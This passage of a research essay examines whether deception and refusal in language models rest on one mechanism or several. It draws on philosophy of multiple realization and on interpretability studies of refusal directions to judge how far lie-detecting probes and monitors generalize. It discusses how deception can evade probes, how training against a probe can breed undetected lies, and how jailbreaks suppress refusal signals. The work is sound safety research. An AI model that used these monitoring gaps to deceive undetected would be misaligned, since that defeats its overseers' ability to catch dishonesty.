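Angelou and Smith ask what evidence would point to tacit representation but don't answer. Failed probes are not enough, because flawed training data can make a probe fail even when a good direction exists.

A stronger case would start with a model that deceives flexibly, for instance by changing its story when the listener learns something new, because a simple habit would be unlikely to explain that behavior. Researchers would then train probes on many such cases, including probes that can combine directions in complex ways. Suppose these probes detected deception in new cases no better than a careful reader of the transcript, while other probes on the same activations could detect what the model knew and what it was trying to do. The failure would then probably not be due to poor probes. Interventions could add to the case if disabling any component reduced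 deception only as much as it reduced planning in general, since no component would then be specific to deception. Even then, a readable state might exist in a form nobody had thought to look for.

A successful probe wouldn't prove that the model represents deception anywhere, either. A probe could learn to recognize positions in which the chess program tends to bring its queen out, even though nothing in the program represents that preference. Smith accepted in the comments that a probe trained on labelled examples might work without anyone understanding how deception relates to the algorithm. If deception were tacit, the probe would be unreliable mainly in unfamiliar situations, where the conditions it had learned to recognize no longer accompanied the behaviour.

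For simple falsehoods, the evidence is mostly against the tacit view. Al Zami and colleagues' probes did fairly well on kinds of lie left out of their training, which would be surprising if the different kinds had nothing readable in common. The question remains open for strategic deception, because the decisive experiment needs the labelled examples that Smith and colleagues could not find.

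## When different realizers still form one kind, and what can be inferred across them

Bechtel and Mundale's complaint about coarse and fine descriptions does not settle which differences count, and without a rule for this we can't say how many realizers deception has. Anyone who relies on a monitor also needs to know when its success on the lies researchers have collected is a reason to expect success on other lies. Philosophers have worked on both problems, mostly using corkscrews and gemstones as examples.

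### Corkscrews, eyes and rewired ferrets

Lawrence Shapiro argued in 2000 that philosophers are too quick to find multiple realization. Two corkscrews that differ only in colour are not different realizations of a corkscrew, because colour makes no difference to pulling corks. Shapiro thinks the same of a steel corkscrew and an aluminium one, because the metals don't differ in any way that matters for pulling corks.

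This standard leads to a dilemma, set out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Suppose two mechanisms do the same job. If they share most of the relevant properties, they are one realizer with incidental differences. If they share few, hardly any interesting generalization will be true of both. All mousetraps can catch mice, for example, but Shapiro calls such generalizations "numbingly dull". In either case, the mechanisms do not form a scientifically useful kind with several realizers.

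The dilemma applies only partly to monitors because their developers can choose what to measure. In the two-dimensional example, both kinds of lie score above zero on the detector with weights (1, 1). This generalization covers both mechanisms and is useful to anyone running a monitor. But it holds because someone chose the weights to fit these two kinds of lie, so it gives no reason to expect a third kind to score above zero.

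Ken Aizawa answers Shapiro more directly. He describes "compensatory differences", in which a change in one part of a mechanism makes up for a change in another, so the result is exactly the same. For example, Detector A gives the activations (3, 2) and (2, 4) the same score. If a later layer of the model used the same weights as Detector A, both activations would affect it identically, even though they differ in both dimensions. This multiple realization would be harmless, because a monitor that reads the same direction as the later layer would detect both.

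Mark Couch pointed out in 2004 that anyone who claims to have found multiple realization must show that the realizers are of different types and that their function is of the same type. Many claims don't show the second. For example, octopus and primate eyes seem to be different types of realizers, since they have different pigments and retinas and focus light in different ways. But they also respond to different stimuli and have different reaction times, so Couch concludes that their functions are similar but not identical.

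Thomas Polger and Shapiro made the test stricter in 2012. The realizers must differ in features that make them count as the same kind of thing, so that they are "differently the same" and not just different. They must also differ by more than the individual variation the higher-level science already recognizes.

According to Polger and Shapiro, a well-known experiment on ferrets fails this test, so it doesn't show that two kinds of brain tissue can realize vision. The experimenters rerouted nerve fibres from the eyes of developing ferrets to the part of the brain that normally processes sound. The ferrets could see, but not as well as ordinary ferrets, and Shapiro argues that the differences in their brains explain only the differences in their vision. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science notes that the tissue receiving the rerouted fibres had also developed some of the anatomy of normal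 visual tissue, so the realizers weren't as different as they first seemed.

The criteria are hard to apply consistently. In 2012, Polger and Shapiro denied that camera eyes and compound eyes are a genuine case of multiple realization, because the two do the same thing in the same way when described coarsely and respond to different light when described finely. In their 2016 book, they count the same pair as a genuine case. Mazviita Chirimuuta objects that the criteria would probably exclude many cases of biological robustness, in which a system keeps working after its mechanisms change.

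These tests also don't show whether a detector will work. A probe that relies on wording can miss a lie with unfamiliar wording, even if the model produces every lie by the same mechanism. Similarly, a machine that has learned to recognize corkscrews by their red handles will miss a black one, even though colour is irrelevant to pulling corks.

### A false fact, an omission and a sycophantic answer

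Suppose a customer asks a dealer's chatbot whether a used car has ever been in an accident, and the records available to the model show a collision in 2021. The model could mislead the customer in at least three ways. It could fabricate an answer, such as "No, never." It could leave out the collision and say only that the car passed its inspection last month, which is true. Or it could agree if the customer says, "I'm a mechanic, and I can tell this car has never been hit."

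Couch's test requires these replies to have the same function, and whether they do depends on how we define deception:

| Definition | Fabricated fact | Misleading omission | Sycophantic answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowing falsehood | Yes | No, because the statement is true | Only if the model still believes the records |
| Strategic deception | Yes, if the model lies to make the sale | Yes, if it leaves out the collision to make the sale | Doubtful |
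| Any reply that leaves the user with a false belief | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The sycophantic answer is a doubtful case of strategic deception because the customer already held the false belief. The model may strengthen that belief, but if its answer serves only to win approval, the customer's error doesn't help it do so. The model would have agreed just as readily with a mechanic who was right.

Under the first definition, the fabrication and the sycophantic answer might be two realizers of one kind, while the omission belongs to a different kind. A probe for knowing falsehoods has therefore not failed if it misses the omission, although the omission may still lead the customer to buy a damaged car. Under the second definition, the fabrication and the omission belong to the same kind. The third definition includes all three, but it also includes honest mistakes, and there is no reason to expect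 those to share a mechanism with lies.

Even when two replies have the same function, researchers must show that their realizers differ in type. Ying and colleagues' probes failed on sycophantic lies, but this doesn't show that the realizers differ, since the model may sincerely have changed its mind. Researchers can't take Couch's two steps separately here, because they need to know what the model believes before they can tell whether the function is the same.

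Polger and Shapiro's criteria are stricter. A fabrication gets the customer to believe a false sentence, while an omission gets the customer to draw a false conclusion from a true one. These are different ways of misleading someone, so they might count as two realizers. But the two replies also differ in content, which alone would make their activations differ. Researchers could separate these effects by comparing each reply with the same sentence said innocently. For example, the omission could be compared with the same reply to a customer who asked only about the inspection, and the fabrication with the same false sentence from a model that had been given the wrong records. If the activation changes from innocent to deceptive were still of different types for the omission and the fabrication, the case for two realizers would be much stronger.

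I don't think a monitor's operator has to wait until we know whether an omission is another realizer of deception or a different kind of act. A probe trained on fabrications may miss the omission in either case. The operator needs to know whether the probe's success with fabrications is evidence about how well it will detect omissions.

### Joining realizers with "or"

Someone who accepts that deception has several realizers could still try to treat them as one kind by defining a deceptive activation as any that fits pattern A or pattern B. Putnam had dismissed the same idea for pain as ad hoc. Jerry Fodor's 1974 argument is the best-known attempt to explain what is wrong with it.

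Kim (1992), in *Multiple Realization and the Metaphysics of Reduction*, identifies two assumptions in Fodor's argument in *Special Sciences*. The first is that to reduce psychology to physics, each psychological kind must match a physical kind. The second is that a list of very different physical kinds joined by "or" is not itself a physical kind. Fodor understands a kind as something that appears in a science's laws, so the second assumption means that such lists can't appear in laws. Under these assumptions, if pain has many different realizers, it can't be reduced to physics, and psychology remains a science in its own right.

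Kim points out that this reasoning may be circular. Fodor's argument would be that the list isn't a kind because it can't appear in laws, and that a generalization that includes the list isn't a law because the list isn't a kind. Fodor needs an independent reason to keep such lists out of laws.

Derk Pereboom and Hilary Kornblith suggested that lists of alternative physical states don't explain anything. We understand why Mary walks down the street if we learn that she wants an ice cream and believes a shop there sells them, but not if we learn only that she was in physical state 1 or 2 or 3. Jaworski (2002), in *Multiple-Realizability, Explanation and the Disjunctive Move*, accepts the example but doubts it shows that the "or" is the problem. The list is also open-ended and purely physical, and either feature might be why it fails to explain. Plato's Socrates had already complained that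 an account of his bones and sinews doesn't explain why he is sitting where he is, and that account contains no "or".

Even if this objection succeeded, it wouldn't count against a detector for A or B, because detecting a lie doesn't require explaining why the model told it. Kim's own diagnosis is much more relevant to monitoring because it concerns prediction.

### Jadeite and nephrite

Kim's argument is about which generalizations are *projectible*, meaning that their observed cases support predictions about unobserved ones. It can be set out in six steps:

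1. A generalization is a law only if it is projectible.
2. Jade is two minerals, jadeite and nephrite, with different molecular structures.
3. If every green sample of jade that anyone had examined was jadeite, the samples would support "jadeite is green" but would be no evidence about nephrite.
4. So "jade is green" is two generalizations joined together, and jade is not a scientific kind.
5. Regularities about a mental state hold because of the physical mechanisms that realize it.
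6. So if pain has realizers of different kinds, pain is like jade, and findings about one realizer don't support predictions about another.

Suppose psychologists confirm that sharp pains at random intervals make people anxious. Kim thinks this would be no reason to expect the same of Martians with a completely different nervous system, because the regularity depends on how human brains are wired. Fodor used multiple realization to defend psychology as an independent science, but if Kim is right, it splits psychology into a separate science for each realizer.

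The third step bears most directly on monitors, and Block (1996), in *Anti-Reductionism Slaps Back*, gives a medical version of it. In his example, records show that 50,000 people with rheumatoid arthritis all improved on ibuprofen. Each of these people also has "arthritis or lupus". If the records supported the claim that ibuprofen helps people with arthritis or lupus, they would also support the claim that it helps people with lupus. But none of the records is about lupus, and adding another 50,000 arthritis patients wouldn't change that.

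For a probe, the equivalent generalization is "the model's lies score above the threshold." If every lie in the tests followed an instruction to deceive, the results support a narrower claim about instructed lies. Kim imagines someone rechecking the records and finding that all the jade was jadeite. It is worth checking a test set of lies in the same way. Most of the lies in Al Zami and colleagues' test were denials of knowledge, so even a perfect score on it would be weak evidence about other kinds of lies.

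Any group can be divided in two, so Kim's argument applies only where there is some reason to think that the cases differ in kind. Green emeralds from Africa are good evidence about the color of emeralds from elsewhere because, as Kim points out, they are the same mineral and so have the similarity that prediction requires. For lies, the reversed scores on denials of knowledge are a reason to think that the cases differ in kind, though a weak one if flawed training data caused the reversal.

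Colin Klein found a similar pattern in materials science. Glass and some steels are both brittle, but few discoveries about brittle steel apply to brittle glass. A shared label, even a scientific one, isn't enough to show that results about one material apply to the other.

### Replies from Fodor and Block

Fodor replied to Kim in 1997, in a second paper called *Special sciences*. According to Block, Fodor argued that the list of jade's possible realizers is closed, since only jadeite and nephrite could be jade, while the list for pain is open, since pain could have realizers that don't exist yet, perhaps in silicon. Block thinks this distinction strengthens Kim's argument. If it is risky to extend a result from one mineral to another, it is riskier to extend it to realizers nobody has seen. The ways a model might deceive also seem to form an open list, so Fodor's distinction gives no reason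 to expect that a monitor that catches the tested forms of deception will catch others.

Block's own reply, which he calls the Disney Principle, is more promising. It holds that the laws of nature limit the ways of doing any given job. Teacups can talk in Disney films, but in the real world anything that talks needs much more structure than a teacup. The harder the job, the fewer ways there are likely to be of doing it, and things that meet the same demands will tend to be alike in other respects.

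Natural selection, learning and deliberate design can also make realizers more similar. Eyes that evolved separately must all carry light to a sensitive surface without destroying the information in it. Children learn fractions from different teachers and reach much the same understanding. Designers make pens from many materials but avoid any that would dissolve in ink, so we can predict some features of a pen we have never seen. Weiskopf (2020), in *The functional unity of special science kinds*, makes a related case from the neuroscience of early vision, where different physical mechanisms converge on the same functional properties.

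Block's best example of a generalization that holds across different realizers is Roger Shepard's work on how animals and people extend what they have learned to new cases. Someone who likes an unfamiliar fruit will probably choose a similar one next time, and the probability falls exponentially as the fruits become less similar. Shepard found this curve for colours in pigeons and for Morse code in people. He also showed that a good engineer would build in the same curve, given a few simple assumptions about the environment. Block would expect to find the curve in the next species anyone tests, and even in an artificial mind.

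Other regularities depend on how a particular brain is built. After losing a hand, some people feel a touch on the cheek as a touch on the missing hand, because adjacent brain areas receive signals from the cheek and the hand. We have little reason to expect this in a creature with a different layout. Block concludes that being a kind is a matter of degree and depends on what we are trying to predict. Pain could be a good kind for predicting what selection or design favours but a poor one for predicting details of the realizer.

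This weakens Kim's claim that samples of one realizer are no evidence about another. Block argues that even in Kim's example of jade, a million green samples of jadeite make it somewhat more likely that nephrite is green, because the two minerals had to look alike for people to call them both jade.

Block thinks that selection makes things similar in what they do and much less similar in how they do it. If deception has to keep a false story consistent to succeed, we can expect a new kind of lie to be consistent too. But probes rely on the lie's direction in activation space, which is a detail of the realizer, much like the layout of the brain areas for hand and cheek. Block's argument therefore supports monitoring a model's behaviour more than monitoring its activations, unless the model has few ways to deceive.

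### Whether training works like selection

Rosenberg (2001), in *On Multiple Realization and the Special Sciences*, draws the opposite lesson from natural selection. Selection favours structures for their effects, so it favours two structures equally if they have the same effects. Over enough time, different structures will come to do the same job. For example, a claim that all genes are made of DNA would have been disproved by the discovery of viruses with RNA genes, and later of prions, proteins that pass on their shape without any DNA or RNA. Competition adds to the variety, because each solution to a problem changes the environment for everything else and creates a need for new solutions.

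Block and Rosenberg wrote long before today's language models, so applying their arguments to training is an inference. Training resembles selection in the respect that Rosenberg emphasizes. It adjusts a model's weights mostly according to the model's outputs, and two sets of weights that produce the same outputs do equally well, whatever their activations look like. Training therefore doesn't directly favour a single deception direction.

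But the variety Rosenberg describes comes from billions of years and countless separate lineages. A language model has one set of weights, and training changes them in small steps. If the model already has a mechanism for saying things it doesn't believe, adjusting that mechanism to handle a new kind of lie may take fewer steps than building another. Nadaf's results on harmful fine-tuning fit this explanation. Training is therefore closer to Block's picture, in which selection works within narrow limits.

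Deception may also be a by-product of training, since developers mostly don't reward models for deceiving people. A model might learn to bluff from stories, to flatter from users' ratings and to deny knowledge from safety training. Block uses "spandrel", Stephen Jay Gould and Richard Lewontin's term, for a trait that exists only because of selection for something else. If training never selected for deception, selection for a common function can't have made these three kinds of lie alike. They could still be alike because the model has few ways of producing a falsehood, but that would need separate evidence.

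Rosenberg's point about competition implies that a developer who penalizes a model whenever a probe fires also rewards it, in effect, for any deception the probe misses. Training can then produce honesty or a new realizer of deception that the probe misses, and developers can't tell which from the probe's scores alone. Using a probe only to monitor the model doesn't create this pressure directly, but developers might still create it by retraining the model until the probe stops firing.

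I expect training to give a model's lies more in common than evolution has given octopus pain and human pain, but not so much that we can skip testing on each new kind of lie.

### One realizer per context

Kim concludes that research on pain has to be local, not that it is pointless. He and David Lewis offered local theories, one for each species, in reply to Putnam. Under such a theory, a creature with a certain structure is in pain exactly when it is in a certain physical state. They think science already works like this. Molecules in a solid can only vibrate, so temperature in a solid is a different quantity from temperature in a gas, and even a vacuum can have a temperature.

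A context-specific detector relies on the same kind of claim, that in conversations of type C, the model is deceiving exactly when its score along a certain direction passes a threshold. Other philosophers had required only that a realizer be sufficient for the mental state. Kim objects that someone designing a system with a mind must control when a state occurs and when it doesn't, which requires a physical condition that is both necessary and sufficient. A detector also needs such a condition, or it will raise false alarms or miss lies.

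The comparison with temperature also shows a difficulty with local detectors. A physicist can tell a gas from a solid without knowing how hot it is. A monitor would likewise have to identify the type of conversation without knowing whether the model is lying, but sometimes the lie itself distinguishes the types. For example, the dealer's chatbot could fabricate or omit information in reply to the same question.

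Kim recognizes that one system might have alternative mechanisms for the same state. He either lets the local physical state be a list of alternatives joined by "or", or narrows the structure further, if necessary to one individual at one time. This preserves his metaphysical account, but he admits that very narrow types may not be worth studying. He thinks human psychology is possible only because people's brains happen to be similar enough. Similarly, a family of detectors is practical only if the mechanisms it covers happen to be similar enough. The overlap among Natarajan and colleagues' type-specific probes is mildly encouraging.

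Block had also long objected that local theories don't say what all pains have in common. Kim answers that all pains may share a pattern of causes and effects, or that there may be a concept of pain that matches no single property in the world. Neither answer would help someone extend a family of deception detectors, because the first describes only what deception does and the second leaves nothing in common but the concept. We could know several directions that each track deception in their own context and still not know where to look for the next one.

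### What 300 successes can show

Suppose a detector catches all 300 instructed lies in a test. If it missed 1% of such lies, the chance of catching all 300 would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9%. So we can say with 95% confidence that it misses no more than about 1% of them. Dividing 3 by the number of cases is a quick way to get this figure. The calculation assumes that the 300 are a random sample of instructed lies, and the result doesn't apply to other types of lies.

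Now suppose that 10% of the lies the model tells in actual use have a realizer that was absent from the test. If the detector misses a share *m* of those, its overall miss rate could be as high as

0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × *m*

If *m* is also 1%, the total is 1%. If *m* is 50%, the total is 5.9%, and if the detector misses every lie of the untested type, the total is 10.9%. The last case is realistic, since Moustafa and colleagues' standard probe caught nearly every lie of one type and almost none of another.

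The formula also shows which further tests are worth running:

| Test results | Highest miss rate, tested type | Highest miss rate, other type | Highest overall miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 of 300 instructed lies caught | 1% | 100% | 10.9% |
| 3,000 of 3,000 instructed lies caught | 0.1% | 100% | 10.1% |
| 300 of 300 instructed lies and 30 of 30 of the other type caught | 1% | 9.5% | About 1.8% |

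Another 2,700 instructed lies barely change the worst case, whereas 30 lies of the neglected type cut it by more than four-fifths. (The last row combines two limits that each hold with 95% confidence, so the confidence in both together is somewhat lower, but at least 90%.)

None of this would be necessary if the original 300 were a random sample of all the lies the model tells in use. Such a sample would have less than a one in ten trillion chance of missing a type that makes up 10% of lies. The 1% limit would then apply to the overall miss rate, however many realizers there were and whether or not anyone could tell them apart. Kim's problem with jade would also disappear if people had sampled at random from all the world's jade.

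Researchers don't have a sample like that. They test on lies they know how to produce and label, and Smith and colleagues found hardly any clear examples of strategic deception to add. The share of untested lies is also unknown, so the 10% here is an assumption. Estimating the real figure would require finding lies the detector may have missed.

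## What interventions on refusal show about one mechanism or several

Researchers have used steering and ablation to study refusal more closely than any other behaviour. Refusal is convenient to study because researchers can label many refusals by a stock phrase such as "I'm sorry", without first working out what the model believes.

### Necessary and sufficient

In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), Arditi, Obeso and colleagues examined 13 openly available chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. In each model they found a direction that separated the average activations on harmful and harmless requests. When they removed this direction, the models largely stopped refusing harmful requests. When they added it, the models refused harmless requests too. For example, a Gemma model refused to list three health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga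 "can be dangerous and potentially harmful".

Arditi and colleagues therefore called the direction both necessary and sufficient for refusal, meaning that refusal stops when the direction is removed and that adding the direction causes refusal. The removal test used 100 harmful requests, so it doesn't show whether removing the direction would stop refusals for other reasons, such as a question being too vague to answer. Arditi and colleagues also picked each direction from many candidates because it had these effects in trial runs. Other directions that separate harmful from harmless requests may not have the same effects.

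The tests also cannot show how many mechanisms lie behind a direction, because removing a direction that several mechanisms depend on would disable all of them.

Several directions can pass both tests in the same model. Suppose a harmful request raises each of two features, *a* and *b*, from 0 to 2, and a later layer makes the model refuse whenever *a* + *b* is above 3. The model refuses harmful requests because their total is 4. Removing either feature leaves a total of 2, so the model complies. Adding 4 to either feature makes the model refuse a harmless request. Each feature is therefore "necessary" and "sufficient" for refusal, although their directions are at right angles.

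If the threshold were 1 instead of 3, the model would still refuse after losing either feature. Neither would be necessary any more, even though the activations on harmful requests would be the same.

Ordinary models seem to resemble the version with the higher threshold. Coalson and Hong (2026), in *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*, note that several studies have found more than one refusal feature, but in the four models they tested, losing one direction stopped most refusals. They conclude that whatever redundancy exists is "not functional". They then trained models to keep refusing when earlier directions were missing. In one such Llama model, the share of harmful requests it answered rose from 0% to only 1% when they removed ten directions together. In a comparison model, whose training had removed only one direction at a time, the share rose to 97%. The number of refusal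 directions therefore doesn't determine how much redundancy a model has.

### Cones of refusal directions

Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, looked for refusal directions by optimization instead of comparing averages. In Gemma, Qwen and Llama models, they found sets of up to five directions, all at right angles to one another, that affected refusal. Mixtures of these directions with positive weights, which together form a *cone*, affected it too. They tested 256 random directions from each cone and found that the weakest ones had less effect as the cone's number of dimensions grew. Larger Qwen models supported cones of more dimensions, perhaps because their activations contain more numbers (5,120 in the 14-billion-parameter model, compared with 1,536 in the smallest).

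A cone shows that more than one line in activation space controls refusal, but it is compatible with a single mechanism. In the example with the threshold of 3, removing any direction between the axes of *a* and *b* from a harmful request's activation, (2, 2), leaves a total of at most 2, so the model complies. Adding four units of the same direction to a harmless request's activation raises the total by at least 4, so the model refuses. Every direction between the axes passes both tests, even though the later layer computes only one sum.

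Researchers therefore need to know whether the directions work independently, and right angles don't guarantee this. Wollschläger and colleagues found a refusal direction at right angles to the one obtained by comparing averages. Removing either direction still weakened the other in later layers, because each layer computes its output from everything it receives. They proposed a stricter standard, *representational independence*. Two directions *λ* and *μ* meet it if, at every layer considered,

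cos(*x*, *λ*) = cos(*x*<sub>−*μ*</sub>, *λ*) and cos(*x*, *μ*) = cos(*x*<sub>−*λ*</sub>, *μ*)

Here *x* is the activation in an ordinary run and *x*<sub>−*μ*</sub> is the activation at the same layer when the researchers remove *μ* throughout the model. In words, removing one direction must not change how closely the activations align with the other.

Several refusal directions came close to this standard, though each additional direction tended to have a smaller effect. In the smallest Gemma model, removing more of them together increased the effect, and removing four or more had a larger effect than removing the original direction. Wollschläger and colleagues take this as evidence for several independent mechanisms.

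It is good evidence for several separate contributions to refusal. But *a* and *b* in the example would also be nearly independent in an activation with thousands of other dimensions, even though a single later step adds them. Whether they count as two mechanisms or one depends on whether we count the inputs to the sum or the sum itself. Wollschläger and colleagues also optimized all their directions towards the same target replies, which they say may have kept them from finding fully distinct mechanisms.

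A search for effective directions could also find some that the model never uses on its own. Wollschläger and colleagues partly address this concern with their finding that changing only the text of a prompt could weaken one of the independent directions.

### Eleven kinds of refusal

Models refuse for many reasons besides harm. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, studied 11 categories, including hate speech, unqualified professional advice, incomplete questions, and requests that treat the model as a person with a body. They computed a direction for each category in three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. In Gemma, the cosine similarity between two categories' directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6, and some pairs were nearly perpendicular. Directions computed from different samples of the same category had similarities of about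 0.95 or more, so sampling noise doesn't explain the differences.

Joad and colleagues then added each direction while the model answered 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests. They chose the requests so that the unaltered model refused half of each group. The table gives some of the results for Gemma. The last column comes from a separate set of 25 harmful requests per direction.

| Source of the direction | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused | Most common type of refusal |
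|---|---|---|---|
| Requests that treat the model as human | 100% | 97% | The model is unable to do it (100%) |
| Incomplete requests | 92% | 94% | The request is unclear (76%) |
| Help with crimes | 100% | 100% | The request is harmful or wrong (88%) |
| Unqualified professional advice | 100% | 100% | The request is harmful or wrong (100%) |

The directions had almost the same effect on whether the model refused, but led it to refuse in different ways. When asked how to steal money from an old lady, a model steered with the first direction replied that it was an AI and couldn't steal. With the second direction, it replied that it didn't understand the question.

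At these strengths the model refuses nearly everything, so any differences would be hard to detect. The pattern also has exceptions. The direction from incomplete requests barely changed Qwen's refusal rates, which ended at 50% and 47%. The differences in style were less clear in Llama and Qwen than in Gemma.

Removing directions produced larger differences. When Joad and colleagues removed the direction derived from safety refusals, refusals of unsafe requests collapsed, but the refusal rate stayed at about 0.3 to 0.5 for requests that were incomplete, unanswerable, beyond the model's abilities or addressed to it as a human. If these rates come from the same balanced set of requests, half of which the unaltered model refuses, the safety direction accounts for less than half of the refusals in each of these four categories, and for none in some.

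### A shared core and specific features

Joad and colleagues explain these results by proposing that all the categories share a core and that each also has features of its own. For example, suppose each category's direction is the sum of two parts of equal length, one common to all 11 categories and one specific to that category, and that all these parts are at right angles to one another. Any two directions then have a cosine similarity of 0.5, in the middle of the range that Joad and colleagues found. Adding any of the directions strengthens the shared part by the same amount, which would explain why the model refuses at similar rates, while the specific part affects the wording.

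The calculation also predicts what remains after removal:

| Direction removed from one category's activation | Shared part left | Specific part left |
|---|---|---|
| The category's own | 0% | 0% |
| Another category's | 50% | 100% |
| The average of all 11 | 0% | 91% |

Joad and colleagues ran a very similar test with one mixed direction built from prompts in all 11 categories. Removing it stopped 87.1% of Qwen's refusals, 69.5% of Llama's and 81.1% of Gemma's in a combined test. Of the 33 single-category directions in the three models, 27 stopped less than a quarter of refusals when removed. If the 11 categories had unrelated directions, removing their average would take away only one eleventh of each, which wouldn't produce the mixed direction's effect. The evidence for a shared core is therefore stronger than the evidence for general lie directions found by pooling datasets, which could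 be sums of unrelated directions that a probe assembled.

In the combined test, removing the safety direction stopped between 1.8% and 14.1% of refusals, which is hard to reconcile with the collapse of safety refusals in the other test.

The cosine similarities by themselves are weak evidence for a shared core. For 10 of the 11 categories, Joad and colleagues subtracted the average of the same pool of harmless prompts, and subtracting a common point makes the resulting directions more alike. Even if the averages were unrelated points, equally spread out in a space of thousands of dimensions, the similarities would be about 0.5.

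Better evidence comes from *sparse autoencoders*, networks trained to rewrite an activation as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. Joad and colleagues found a small group of features active in refusals across the categories and a larger group active in only one or a few. Some of the specific features occurred with legal disclaimers, others with terse expressions of confusion. Ying and colleagues describe truth similarly, with general and specific directions in the same space.

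However, a feature that appears in refusals need not cause them. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) breaks a refusal direction into features and finds several that are typical of the style of refusals. Only one of these causes refusals, and it promotes the reply's opening word, "As". The same search through 32,768 features found no counterpart for wrong answers, only features for topics, phrasing and formatting. Refusal may therefore fit the single-direction view unusually well, since lies have no stock opening.

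### Recognizing harm and declining to help

Before a model refuses a harmful request, it normally has to recognize the harm. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) compared activations at two points, the last token of the user's request and the last token of the whole prompt, which follows formatting added by the chat software. When the model mistakenly accepted harmful requests, their activations resembled those of other harmful requests at the end of the request, but those of accepted harmless requests at the end of the prompt. Harmless requests that the model mistakenly refused showed the opposite pattern.

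In Llama 2, Zhao and colleagues found a cosine similarity of only about 0.1 between the harmfulness direction and the refusal direction. Adding either one made models refuse harmless requests, so counting refusals couldn't distinguish the two directions. They therefore asked the model whether a request could cause harm, allowing only "Certainly" or "No" as answers. For a harmless request, adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No".

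This is good evidence that the two directions do different things, but weaker evidence that the refusal direction leaves the model's judgment of harm unchanged. "No" is itself a word of refusal, so a direction that promotes such words would produce it even if the judgment had changed. In an exchange with a reader, Zhao and colleagues accepted that their refusal direction may work in this shallow way, by promoting words of refusal instead of a decision to decline.

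*Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) finds a similar separation in a multilingual model. The difference between harmful and harmless requests is largest in the middle layers, while the change that accompanies refusal grows towards the last layers. The cosine similarity between the difference and the change never exceeds 0.10. The paper uses this separation to explain how a model can recognize harm about equally well across languages but refuse more often in some languages than in others.

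*Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) gives a likely reason why one direction controls so much. At the token just before the reply, the activations of four models had only about 9 to 15 effective dimensions. In the three models where the comparison was made, the tokens that carry a request's content had more than 33. Anything that leads a model to refuse must pass through these few dimensions to affect the start of the reply. The models differ in what feeds into them. In OLMo, refusal depended on a signal of harm and hardly at all on the wider moral content the model used to judge right and wrong, while Llama's refusals drew on that wider content.

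Models may also use more varied directions to represent harm than to refuse. Zhao and colleagues found that harmfulness directions varied more across risk categories than refusal directions did. *Death by a Thousand Directions* (2025) reports that directions for many kinds of harm lie in a low-dimensional subspace with one dominant direction. *Harmfulness directions in OLMo*, which analyzes directions at different stages of training, concludes that the directions share a region but don't converge on one direction. So researchers may count more mechanisms where the model recognizes harm than where it starts its reply.

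A monitor for harmful requests should read the model's recognition of harm instead of its refusal. Zhao and colleagues found that some jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's refusals) suppress the refusal signal but leave the harmfulness signal strong. A monitor on the refusal direction would therefore miss the requests that the model fails to refuse. Zhao and colleagues built a detector on the harmfulness signal of a Qwen model. It correctly classified 75% of jailbreaks that used persuasion, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a separate model trained to recognize unsafe content. Fine-tuning the Qwen model to accept harmful requests left the harmfulness signal largely unchanged. *HARC* (2026) describes a training method that couples the harmfulness and refusal directions so that recognizing harm leads to refusal.

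### Many copies, or many ways?

Some of the evidence for multiple deception directions comes from repeatedly removing a probe's direction and training a new probe, as Ying and colleagues did with truth. In *Caught in the Act*, Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025) used this procedure on models that argued for right and wrong answers to exam questions. They counted about 20 directions that carried information about deception in a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model and nearly 100 in larger ones.

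These directions are better candidates for redundant realizers than for alternative ones. Suppose a model used 20 alternative realizers equally often, with only one in each deceptive argument. A probe on one of them would detect 5% of the deceptive arguments. If it had no false alarms on an equal number of honest arguments, its accuracy would be 52.5%. The first probes on the larger models had accuracies from 70% to more than 90%, so their directions must carry information about most of the same arguments.

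The experiment doesn't show that any of the directions realizes deception. Boxo and colleagues never tested whether the model uses them, and one signal can be detected along many directions in a high-dimensional space. The experiment also covered only one kind of deception, arguing for a wrong answer on instruction, so it couldn't show whether the model uses other directions when it bluffs or feigns ignorance. To find alternation, researchers would have to check whether one direction detects the lies that another misses.

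A third possibility is a backup that does nothing until another part fails. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) found that when one attention layer was removed, a later one sometimes increased its contribution. This happened even though parts of the model were never switched off at random during training, as developers sometimes do to make networks more robust.

Removal tests can understate a component's importance because of self-repair, in which other components compensate for the one removed. For most prompts and layers, McGrath and colleagues found that a layer's direct contribution to the answer was larger than the loss from removing it. Prakash, Yeo and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond I'm Sorry, I Can't*, found the same kind of backup in refusal, where some features stay inactive until researchers suppress others.

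Such backups matter more for interpreting removal tests than for monitoring, because an undamaged model may never use them. Models also differ in how much redundancy they have. *Component and Dimension Sparsity in Transformer Refusal Mechanisms* (2026) finds that 28% to 48% of the relevant components are enough to reproduce most or all of the steering effect in four models. In two of those models, the remaining components could also steer refusal weakly on their own.

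### Detecting without controlling, and controlling without detecting

A hypothetical model with three features, *signal*, *supply* and *echo*, shows how the features useful for detection can differ from those that control refusal. Suppose the model refuses whenever *signal* × *supply* is above 1, and no later layer uses *echo*.

| Feature | Value on harmless requests | Value on harmful requests | Detects harmful requests? | Effect of removing it |
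|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signal | 0 | 2 | Yes | Refusals stop |
| Echo | 0 | 3 | Yes | None |
| Supply | 1 | 1 | No | Refusals stop |

An *echo* is a by-product of the mechanism that produces a behavior. It reveals that the mechanism is active, but suppressing it doesn't change the behavior. The mechanism depends on a *supply* direction, but that direction is also present when the mechanism is inactive, so it can control the behavior without detecting it. Control without detection can also arise when researchers add so much of a direction that they push activations to values that never occur in normal use.

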